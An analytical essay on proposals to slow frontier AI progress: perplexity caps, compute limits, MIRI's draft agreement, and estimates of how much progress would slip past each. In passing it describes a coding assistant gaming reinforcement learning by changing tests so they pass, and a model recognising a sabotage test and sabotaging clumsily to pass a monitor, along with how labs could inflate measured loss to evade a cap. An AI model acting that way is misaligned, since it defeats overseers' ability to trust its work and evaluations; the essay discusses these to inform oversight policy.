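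Even those totals are too high, because researchers keep using the previous model during a wait and lose only the difference between it and the new one. Work moved easily to other models in August, when OpenAI had to restrict its new Astra model to more secure computers. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2% from a larger base, making up about 85% of the loss, though those models may have been less useful for research. A rule that aims to slow research would have to cover every model good enough to help with it.

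It would also have to define AI research, and Lorica asks what should count as AI-driven self-improvement. Asking an agent to invent a new training method surely counts. Asking it to fix a slow program that copies data between computers is ordinary engineering, and the hospital's billing office might make the same request. At an AI company, though, the repair could speed up every experiment that uses the data. A company could try to get around the rule by splitting a research project into hundreds of such requests.

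It is easier to check who is using a tool than what they are using it for. Few organizations can build frontier models, so a regulator could watch those few and leave ordinary customers alone. AI companies are customers too, since some Google DeepMind employees may use Anthropic's Claude Code, according to The Decoder. A supplier could refuse or report such accounts. No supplier can do this for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

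The evidence does exist inside a company, because its computers can record every experiment and every request to an agent. Amodei wants the law to require that evaluators have the same access as employees. They could then read samples of those records and ask why an agent was working on the training code. OpenAI wants regulators to make companies publish figures like its own on agent use. These measures could probably catch a company that openly ignored the rule, but they would be much less useful for judging borderline requests. METR's experience at Anthropic also suggests that the public might never see the evidence.

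A rule could avoid these questions by limiting results instead. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* describes a speed limit under which a company works out how fast it can safely advance its capabilities and promises to go no faster. The limit would apply whether a person or an agent wrote the code. Forethought would let a company break the promise if keeping it meant falling behind a clearly less cautious competitor. In a close race, several companies could claim that exception at once.

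### Moving the effort into tools

The economics writer Noah Smith calls the use of AI to design better AI the biggest question in the debate over pacing. Smith thinks there is a substantial chance that AI will use engineered viruses to kill most people within a decade or two, but he has not taken a side on pacing. He gave the question to Fist and Khan, who answered it in two guest posts on his blog.

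Fist and Khan's proposal is close to holding capability fixed while tools improve. They would prepare now for a temporary limit on automated AI research, but impose it only if the risks proved serious. The government would identify dangerous research activities and set thresholds for them. It would then encourage companies to move staff and computing power into safety research and applied tools such as AlphaFold. Fist and Khan argue that overall innovation need not slow, because the same resources would produce inventions in other fields.

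OpenAI's experience in August supports part of this, since the company quickly found other uses for the computing power. But it used that power for its other AI models, and nothing about the restriction directed it toward medicine or safety. The incentives would have to do that, and they would have to compete with the value of being first to a better model.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, lists measures meant to be worth adopting even if the danger proves small. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, welcomed it in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), where he compared such proposals to fitting a vehicle with more pedals and sensors so that people could slow down in a crisis. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes a firmer approach. It proposes controlling when developers may build AI above a given level of capability, whatever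 methods they use, starting with domestic regulation.

A reader of Smith's blog saw a contradiction in Fist and Khan's plan. One of its seven goals is to extend the American lead in AI, which would seem to require more of the frontier research that the plan might have to restrain. The United States could also extend its lead by slowing its rivals, for example through the chip export controls that Amodei supports. But if it extended its lead by building stronger models faster, it would use up the time the plan is supposed to gain.

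## What happens if only pretraining is capped?

In an essay of November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposes that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and promise not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior. He argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction of text. One reason he wants to limit perplexity is that a limit on results would apply whether people or AI agents did the research. His is the most concrete proposal for a cap so far, because OpenAI published its own models' scores with it.

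In the simplest version, the only limit would be on perplexity. Companies would agree not to train a base model that predicts text better than a set level. They could still do as much post-training as they liked, let models reason for longer, and improve the software around them.

### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). For GPT-3.5 and every later model, it has measured perplexity on a sample of its internal code that it keeps out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures as log-perplexities, also called pretraining losses. One divided by the perplexity is the probability that the model typically gave to the correct next token.

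| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Model or ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Models begin solving open mathematical problems |
| 0.70 | 2.01 | 50% | Further transformative abilities expected from here |
| 0.68 | 1.97 | 51% | Far end of the same window |

The differences in loss look small because they are averages over single tokens, but they compound over a passage. For a 100-token function in a program, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives the actual text a probability about ten billion times higher than GPT-3.5 does.

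Later improvements may also be worth more than earlier ones of the same size. Much of a program is easy to predict, such as a closing bracket or a variable name that has already appeared several times. Even a weak model predicts those tokens correctly, so a strong model can improve only on the rest, and predicting those may require knowing what the program is for or whether a calculation is correct.

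As the loss fell, models became able to converse fluently, then to do expert-level cybersecurity work, then to produce results on open problems in mathematics (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Pachocki extrapolates from this record to the window between 0.68 and 0.70. He doesn't know what the next abilities will be, and says developers may not be testing for them today.

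OpenAI could reach that window soon. Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the published figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, a model with a loss of 0.76 would reach 0.70 in less than five months and 0.68 in about six. At the slower rate, it would take 2.7 and 3.6 years. The faster rate is based on less than a year of models, so it could easily change. Pachocki thinks the rate could rise, since AI may help produce a burst of new pretraining methods as early as 2027.

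### A limit tied to better monitoring

Pachocki gives a successor to chain-of-thought monitors as an example of the progress he wants to see first. Such a monitor, often another AI model, reads the steps a reasoning model writes and looks for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test. This works only while the written steps reflect what the model is doing. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects today's main auditing methods to get worse as loss falls. He also expects models to get better at noticing when someone is testing or training them.

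He therefore wants an industry standard that sets a first limit and specifies what developers must achieve before they exceed it. More limits would follow in the same way. Developers would also agree on how to evaluate the new models, share more information, and try to find flaws in each other's safety arguments by the time anyone first uses such a model.

The essay gives neither a level for the first limit nor a starting date, as Stanciuc notes. Several OpenAI employees quickly responded that they weren't making a specific proposal, according to Davidmanheim. Pachocki was firmer about the principle in an interview published on December 7, telling MIT Technology Review, "We must establish a stopping point", as The Rupture Brief reports.

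The milestone may be harder to define than the limit. Suppose developers may continue once they have a monitor that catches 99 out of 100 acts of sabotage staged by testers. A model that recognizes the test could sabotage clumsily, and the monitor would pass. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If he is right, developers would have to either stay below the limit for a long time or cross it on weak evidence.

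Pachocki concedes four weaknesses in perplexity as a basis for limits, which Larsen and colleagues summarize:

1. Scores are hard to compare between companies.
2. A score is detached from evaluations that people can act on.
3. Perplexity does not account for advances outside pretraining.
4. Nobody knows how low it can go.

The unknown floor exists because no model could predict every token. A programmer who needs a name for a variable might choose any of several, and nothing earlier in the file determines which. The loss therefore has two parts:

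$$L = H + D$$

H is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have on the text, and D is how much higher the model's loss is. OpenAI can measure the model's loss, L, but not H. A fall in L from 0.76 to 0.70 removes more than a third of D if H is 0.60, but only about an eighth if H is 0.30. The chart looks the same in both cases, although the first is a much bigger step toward perfect prediction.

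It is just as hard to tell from a model's loss what the model can do. A loss of 0.70 does not show whether it can break into a hospital's network or design a pathogen. In a post quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, points out that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Anyone choosing a first limit would have to guess, and would probably leave a margin for error.

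Larsen and colleagues are not very worried about the unknown floor or the missing link to evaluations. They say both matter mainly for deciding when to slow down, and they think companies should slow down now. That answer works for someone who shares their view of the danger, but a government that wanted to keep useful tools and stop just short of dangerous ones would still need to know which abilities appear at which loss.

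### Equal loss, unequal models

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while reasoning models arrived and capability rose steeply. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the company's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

Kaplan, at Anthropic, replied to Pachocki on December 4 with the company's loss curve and a comparison of particular models. The figures below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply. The capability scores are from Anthropic's internal index, which, like Epoch AI's, puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.

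| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Claude models | 140 |

If governments had banned all models with a loss below 0.90 in early 2024, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 would still have been legal. GPT-4.5 would have been illegal, even though it was weaker than o3, scoring 12 points lower.

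A law that capped only pretraining would still have held back some capability. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o without the heavy reasoning training that o1 and o3 received. If OpenAI had given GPT-4.5's base model that training, the result would probably have been stronger than o3.

But progress at nearly constant loss was fast. OpenAI gained 22 points on Epoch AI's index in the 11 months from GPT-4o (May 2024) to o3 (April 2025). Anthropic gained 10 points in the eight months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both companies improved at least as fast as the frontier as a whole, which rose about 15 points a year. Some of this progress may be hard to repeat, because reinforcement learning for reasoning started from a small base.

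A cap on perplexity would also not limit any gain from longer reasoning. Pachocki points out, according to overfeed.news, that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity. OpenAI measures how well the base model predicts a fixed piece of code, so the score is the same whether customers later let the model reason for ten seconds or ten hours.

These other routes don't improve every ability equally. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up with reasoning models on three of four measures. On the fourth, an index made from WeirdML V2, scores kept rising at their old rate. WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and one explanation Epoch AI offers is that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on working under such tight restrictions. A pretraining cap might therefore hold back some abilities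 more effectively than others, and coding with tools and repeated attempts, which the 2030 assistant's customers pay for, would be among the hardest to hold back.

### How much progress would get through?

Ivanov, working at the research group Aether, tried to quantify this. He used every open-weight reasoning model for which he could find both a score on Epoch AI's index and the base model it came from, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not fit on his machine. His sample had 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

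He then measured each base model's log-perplexity on text from after all the models' training data ended, adjusting for the different ways in which the models split text into tokens. Finally, he fitted a straight-line relationship:

$$\text{capability score} = a + b \times (\text{log-perplexity}) + c \times (\text{release date})$$

The number b measures how much scores rise as prediction improves, and it is negative because lower perplexity goes with higher scores. The number that matters for a cap is c, the yearly gain among models whose bases predict text equally well. It combines everything that improved outside pretraining loss. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores among the 19 models.

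Ivanov found that c, the rate of progress at fixed perplexity, was 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). Frontier open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at fixed perplexity was 52% as fast as progress with no limit (interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov writes that if the result transfers to other models, a perplexity cap can at most halve the speed of AI progress.

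With a perplexity cap, scores would rise by 13.8 points over two years, compared with 26.6 points without it. If a government wanted to keep capability within a range of 10 points, at these rates the best models would cross that range in about 17 months with the cap and 9 months without it. General capability would not stay fixed while the coding assistant improved. By 2030, four years after the cap began, the assistant's model would have gained almost 28 points, more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

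A cap on pretraining would help tools too, but in a way that lets more capability past the cap. If companies aren't allowed to lower the loss, they can use better pretraining methods to reach the same loss with a smaller model that costs less to run. The assistant's maker could then spend the savings on longer reasoning.

Ivanov is unsure that the 52% estimate applies to the leading companies' closed models, especially if a cap made post-training and inference compute the only ways to improve. Simple changes to the method barely affected the estimate. More drastic ones, such as using models from just one company, moved it further, but always within the range of uncertainty.

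An actual cap on pretraining would probably increase capability gains from training it doesn't cover, because staff and computing power now used for pretraining would become available for reinforcement learning.

However, some of the gain that Ivanov measured at fixed perplexity may have come indirectly from other models with lower perplexity. Makers of open-weight models can train on the answers of closed models that are stronger partly because of better pretraining. If a cap covered everyone, this help would run out.

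Pretraining has also become a bigger source of progress at OpenAI since Ivanov's data began. In 2024 a cap would have stopped very little progress, because the company's loss was hardly falling. In 2026 loss is falling seven times as fast, so the same cap might stop well over half of current progress. Nobody has published the losses and capability scores of enough closed models from the past year to settle this.

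Even at the favorable end of the interval, capability would grow too fast to stay within a narrow bound. If only 35% of progress continued, open-weight models would still gain about 4.7 points a year and cross the 10-point range in a little over two years. For the frontier as a whole, Ivanov cites Epoch AI's trend of 16.6 points a year. 52% of that is 8.6 points, slightly more than the yearly growth before April 2024, when models advanced from InstructGPT to GPT-4.

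### Can companies move their own scores?

The argument so far assumes that everyone can measure perplexity honestly and in the same way. At present, each company tests its models on its own private code. One company's code may be more predictable than another's, so a loss of 0.80 can mean different things at Anthropic and OpenAI. oaoage reports that only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable, not the levels.

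A second mismatch arises because companies split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so each token is easier to predict. Suppose two companies test their models on the same piece of code. The first splits it into 150 tokens and has a loss of 0.80 per token, while the second splits it into 200 tokens and has a loss of 0.60 per token. The total loss is 120 in both cases, so the models predict the code equally well. But a rule that loss can't fall below 0.70 per token would forbid only the second model.

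Dividing the total by the number of characters solves this, giving both models a score of 0.20 per character. OpenAI's employees said such an adjustment was not hard, and Ivanov made one for his 19 models. Davidmanheim accepts that but argues that people who want a common rule should make it fair from the beginning, instead of leaving others to explain why it needs adjusting. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble one dataset for testing every company's models. Scoring the models per character on that dataset would remove most of the difficulty of comparing them.

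OpenAI's curve may contain a mismatch of this kind. The company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the blog Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for the change. If they don't, the nearly flat stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 could hide some improvement or decline.

The philosopher Toby Ord also has doubts about the curve, and worries that its shape is an artifact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase calls this unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has only a little held-out data. Ord has also objected that the test text is code. Developers have emphasized code more in recent models, so those models might have become much better at predicting code without becoming much better at predicting anything else. In that case the steep fall of 2026 would exaggerate the general improvement, and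 a limit set on this test would mostly limit coding.

Ivanov has some evidence on the second doubt. He measured perplexity on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection. The three sets of scores were closely correlated, and his main result hardly changed with the choice of text. That makes Ord's objection less worrying for open-weight models. OpenAI's training mix could still differ, and the company could check by publishing its losses on ordinary prose.

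Cheating is a harder problem, because a cap gives companies a reason to raise the measured loss of a model that is slightly too good. Researchers have normally tried to lower loss, and nobody gained by making a good model look bad.

Training a model never to write the letter Z, which gives it infinite perplexity, is the crudest way around the cap. A much smaller change would be enough. Suppose a base model's loss must be at least 0.76, and a company's new model would have a loss of 0.70 without manipulation. The company picks some tokens that together make up one in 300 of the tokens in the test text, and trains the model to give them a probability of one in a billion whenever they come next. The loss on each of those tokens rises from about 0.7 to about 20.7, which raises the average loss over all the text by 0.067, to 0.767. This makes the model legal, and the company could then teach it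 in post-training to use those tokens normally.

An auditor who checked the loss on each token would notice something this odd. A subtler company could make the model slightly less certain about every prediction. That also raises the loss, but it doesn't change how the model ranks possible tokens, so the company can undo it by adjusting a single number. Auditors could make the same adjustment and see the loss drop.

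Larsen and colleagues describe what good auditors would do more generally. They would read the pretraining code and inspect the data, and might briefly train the model further to bring out any ability the company had deliberately hidden. This would probably expose blatant cheating. It is less clear what auditors should do about a company that has changed its methods for good reasons. A model trained to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words in the middle of a text, may do poorly at predicting the next token while being very capable. Even small choices affect the score, and oaoage lists the formatting of the test as one of them.

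The critics disagree about how serious this is. Stein-Perlman thinks it is surely easy to raise perplexity with almost no loss of the abilities a company cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be trivially easy, but thinks perplexity is still harder to game than most other plausible measures. Larsen and colleagues consider a concrete number less open to abuse than a rule that lets companies proceed once they have written a convincing safety argument. A company can train a model to fail on a particular text only if it knows what the text is, so keeping the test data secret and replacing it often would remove the easiest way to cheat.

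### A push toward reinforcement learning

Kaplan also warns that a pretraining limit could make AI development less safe. Companies that are not allowed to improve their base models would put more effort into reinforcement learning, and The Rupture Brief quotes him as saying that this "may be a more dangerous path".

Reinforcement learning teaches a model to do whatever gets a high score from the grader, which is not always what the developer wanted. Suppose the company that makes the coding assistant rewards it when a program passes its tests. The assistant can earn the reward by fixing the program or by changing the tests so that they always pass. If the grader misses the changed tests even occasionally, training makes the assistant more likely to change tests again. More reinforcement learning gives the model more chances to find such tricks and makes it better at carrying them out.

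A cap could therefore make the condition for lifting it harder to meet. The companies are supposed to use the extra time to learn to monitor their models, but meanwhile they would be giving those models more of the reinforcement learning that can teach them to cheat. It is uncertain how much weight this concern deserves. Companies already do a great deal of reinforcement learning, and a cap would add to it without introducing a new danger. According to oaoage, Kaplan himself writes that the evidence is preliminary and circumstantial, and that there is not yet a solid science of alignment.

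He would use several measures together. Anthropic plans to track models' overall capability, their ability to get around monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. It also offers to share data with OpenAI and others, and to keep working with outside evaluators who audit developers. Some of this builds on Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which describes ways to record how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee the company's agents, and where its computing power goes.

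A limit on overall capability would have covered the models that a loss limit missed. A limit of 141 on Anthropic's index would have allowed GPT-4.5 in early 2025 but not o1 or o3. A measure of how well models evade monitoring is also closer to what Pachocki wants his limits to protect, since a model could learn to hide its intentions while its perplexity stayed the same.

Developers can calculate loss during pretraining, but they can measure final capability only once the model exists. By then they have spent most of the money, and someone could steal the weights. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A rule could use loss to trigger outside inspection and a capability score as the actual limit. For that to work, evaluators would have to try hard to get the best performance out of each model, since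 GPT-6.2 Astra's score on one benchmark changed by about 30 points depending on the software around it.

### Incomplete, but better than nothing?

Larsen and colleagues consider a simple limit, in which companies agree not to train models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They conclude that it would be good, though not as good as other ways of slowing AI down. They say progress outside pretraining shows that the limit is incomplete, but that this alone doesn't make it harmful. Halving the speed of AI progress would still give safety researchers more time.

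They respond to the problem of gaming by arguing that a first standard could improve with use. Companies would agree on a rule, auditors would notice the worst abuses, and everyone would amend the rule. Someone would need the authority to amend it, which is one reason they want a reasonable third party in charge.

Larsen and colleagues also consider whether a weak limit could make a stronger one less likely. A company that had signed up to a perplexity limit might tell lawmakers that it was already doing its part. They think the benefit of having any real standard most likely outweighs this risk, because later agreements could add limits on post-training. This is an uncertain political forecast.

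They worry more about the unused methods that would build up during a cap. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also limited research into better pretraining methods, so that companies could not jump ahead as soon as the limit rose.

Stein-Perlman is more strongly opposed, and the buildup is his deciding objection. He expects the slowdown would probably end at once if China stole the accumulated methods. He thinks it is a mistake to restrict which models companies may create, and that perplexity is a poor way to do it. He would limit computing power instead. Davidmanheim would first stop all training until developers had agreed on rules.

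A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, makes the best case for looking at loss alongside computing power. In a comment quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, Tenobrus is unsure that perplexity is exactly the right measure but considers it much better than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using the same computing power more efficiently. If a company finds a way to train a stronger base model on the chips it already has, the model's loss falls, so a perplexity limit can stop the company even though its use of computing power hasn't changed.

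## Would a limit on computing power hold, or would better methods get round it?

Stein-Perlman would limit computing power instead of perplexity, and Aguirre's plan also includes such limits. Tenobrus's point counts against both proposals, since developers keep getting more capability out of the same chips. How long a limit could hold depends on how fast developers improve their methods and whether they can keep improving them without ever-larger training runs.

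### Why computing power is the usual target

Anyone who knows the hardware can estimate how much arithmetic a training run involves before it starts. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication:

$$\text{FLOP} = \text{chips} \times \text{top speed of each} \times \text{share of top speed in use} \times \text{seconds}$$

Sixteen H100s, Nvidia chips often used as a yardstick, can perform 10²² FLOP in about a week at half their top speed, and 10²⁴ in two years. The amount of arithmetic is a rough guide to what the finished model will be able to do, though no similar calculation can show this directly. Using more computing power has reliably produced more capable models, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

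Chips are also easier to find than software. The most detailed plan for using this fact is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence built with anything like today's methods could kill everyone. Scher and colleagues point out that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print them. A data center with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because it is large and uses a lot of electricity, and intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. Finding one with fewer than about 100 would be quite difficult.

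Training a model is much easier to monitor than its use. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Its weights fit in about a terabyte of storage, and nobody knows how to prove that a company has deleted every copy. Barnett, who also worked on MIRI's agreement, concludes that governments should stop anyone from training dangerous models in the first place.

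### MIRI's draft agreement

The agreement would start with the United States and China and expand to as many countries as possible. It would set separate rules for three sizes of training run, and a stricter limit for further training of existing models.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, written consent from American and Chinese inspectors |
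| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

The upper limit is below what developers were using in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows what scale is dangerous, and because they expected training methods to improve before any agreement took effect. People could keep using the models available when the agreement began, including versions of ChatGPT.

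To enforce the limits, governments would have 120 days to bring every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Large data centers could stay where they were. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips but could use them remotely. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onward.

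Inspectors then have to tell permitted use from forbidden training. They could stay on site, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether it matches. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does, so slow cables between chips could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Countries could also request inspections of suspicious sites, up to 20 a year in any one country, with access within 24 hours.

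The agreement would also ban some research, because limiting only computing power would let AI improve through better methods. Scientists could not research better ways to train general models, training across many scattered sites, or more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues propose checking compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and protecting whistleblowers. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments would still allow and encourage work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or diagnosis.

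For the makers of the 2030 coding assistant, this is close to the original claim. They could keep an existing model, write better software around it and train it a little further for billing work, but they might struggle to make it much cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better methods cut the cost of running open models at a given level of performance to about a third each year, or roughly tenfold in two years. The same research can make a model more capable, because developers can spend the savings on longer reasoning, and the draft's commentary would extend the ban to some methods for running models. More efficient chips would be forbidden too, so much of the expected fall in price might never happen.

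Scher and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their plan. They call their numbers guesses, and say the agreement would sacrifice useful AI and could give authoritarian governments new tools. A state might also run a secret project. The plan relies on on-site inspectors because chips that could reliably report their own use were probably two to five years away. It also works only while strong models need large training runs, and the authors already saw reasoning models beginning to change that.

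In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that running existing models did not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. That assumption now looks weaker, because METR has since tentatively estimated that AI assistance nearly doubled the pace of improvement at Anthropic. If the estimate is right, an agreement signed now would have to cover how people use the best models as well as how they train new ones, which Scher and colleagues considered much harder than covering training alone.

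### How a fixed limit erodes

Without an effective research ban, a training limit gets looser every month even if nobody changes the number. Let T be the time in which better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result. After t months, a limit of C buys as much capability as

$$C \times 2^{t/T}$$

would have bought when the limit began. With T at eight months and a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, two years is three doublings. Developers could then do what once took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, without breaking the rule.

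The eight-month estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which studied 231 models published from 2012 to 2023 and gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That estimate is now out of date. In February 2026, Anson Ho, who also worked on that study, put the current rate at about tenfold a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. Unlike the older figure, Ho's is meant to include post-training.

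| Estimate | Yearly gain | T | Multiplier after two years | Multiplier after four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8× | 8 months | 8 | 64 |
| Ho, low end | 2× | 12 months | 4 | 16 |
| Ho, best guess | 10× | 3.6 months | 100 | 10,000 |
| Ho, high end | 50× | 2.1 months | 2,500 | about 6 million |

Governments could keep lowering the limit to compensate, but they would also have to lower the number of chips that people may own without inspection. After two years at the older rate, MIRI's allowance of 16 H100s would have to shrink to two. At Ho's best guess, it would have to be about a sixth of one chip, so inspectors would have to look for individual gaming computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer machines, and think it would be wrong to try.

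Nobody knows the rate well. Companies seldom publish how much computing they used, few benchmarks last long enough to show a trend, and Ho says his answer might change from day to day. Some higher estimates also measure something slightly different. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at how quickly developers reduced the training needed to match an existing model, and found gains of 16-fold to 60-fold a year. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the result depends heavily on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers had used a great deal of computing to make up for inefficient methods, so any competent successor would look like rapid progress.

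A limit on computing power can still slow AI progress even if better methods gradually get round it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) divides the growth in AI training into three factors. Each year, hardware provides about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as many dollars, and better methods get about three times as much out of each operation. Multiplied together, these give 11.25-fold growth a year. A fixed limit on the computing power used for training would stop growth from the first two factors, leaving the growth of about threefold a year from better methods.

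If capability rises steadily with the logarithm of this combined quantity, progress under the limit would be 45% as fast as without it (log 3 / log 11.25). With Ho's tenfold rate for methods, it would be 64% as fast. Ivanov's estimate for a perplexity limit, 52%, falls between the two. That agreement is partly luck, but on these figures neither kind of limit comes close to holding capability fixed.

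### Do better methods need bigger computers?

A limit on computing power might also slow the search for better methods, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined this by listing 36 pretraining improvements used in two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and working out how much computing went into the experiments that introduced each one.

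About half of the methods could have been developed with no more computing than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100s. A quarter used almost no arithmetic, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and could be checked without training a whole model. The experiments behind the Transformer, the design that nearly all language models now use, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. On MIRI's assumptions about speed, 16 H100s could repeat them in under an hour without any inspection.

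Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers published, so he missed the failed attempts and often the later tests at larger scale. He also left out post-training and the secret methods of closed companies. The median amount of computing used to develop an innovation was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and would reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028 if that continued. A strict limit might then slow research more than it would have in the past. But researchers with fewer chips would probably waste less, stop unpromising experiments sooner and look for methods that suit small machines.

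*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives more reason to think a limit could work. Epoch AI's older study implied that methods had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of this gain, Gundlach and colleagues removed or replaced one improvement at a time in small models and measured how much more computing the models then needed to reach the same loss. The improvements they tested made less than a tenfold difference in total.

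Gundlach and colleagues then compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network, at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy target for loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, and when they projected it to the training runs of 2023, they got a factor of 352. In their full reconstruction, methods had become 3,360 times more efficient. Two changes whose benefits depend on scale accounted for 88% of that gain, measured logarithmically: the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from.

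This matters for a limit because some progress that looks like new ideas may really be old ideas paying off on bigger computers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows the difference with two simple models. If A is the quality of the methods and F is the computing power used in training, the usual assumption is the first of these, and the second is an extreme alternative:

$$\text{capability} = A \times F \qquad \text{or} \qquad \text{capability} = \min(A, F) \times F$$

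Suppose a law fixes computing power, F, at 100 while the quality of methods, A, rises from 100 to 1,000. In the first model, capability rises tenfold. In the second, it stays the same because better methods don't help without more computing power. A fixed limit would then hold indefinitely, but raising it to 1,000 would immediately increase capability a hundredfold.

The truth is probably somewhere between the two. Gundlach and colleagues used models with at most 29 million parameters, and Ho points out that they had to extrapolate their results across about five orders of magnitude. They did not test better training data, which Ho suspects is responsible for much of the recent progress. He notes that capability has improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if better methods help only at larger scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models*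 (2024), the older Epoch AI study, reports that the effect of new methods on how models improve with scale looked negligible.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the further possibility that developers found methods that suit large computers because they expected to have larger computers every year. Under a permanent limit, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that need less computing power. So the historical pattern probably overstates how well a limit would hold, though nobody has tested this by having a large group of good researchers work under a fixed limit for several years.

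Ho and colleagues tried to measure how much capability had risen each year among models trained with similar amounts of computing power. Their estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units on their original scale, with a median of about 0.4. That range is too wide for a government to predict whether its limit would last two years or twenty.

### Ways round that need no large training run

Longer reasoning is the simplest way to get more out of an existing model. Gundlach and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that moving from ordinary models to reasoning models helped about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, at a much higher cost per answer. MIRI's training limits don't restrict longer reasoning. Barnett thinks governments might have to monitor it if it can make a model dangerous. But if that takes thousands of chips, it could happen only in data centers that inspectors already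 watch.

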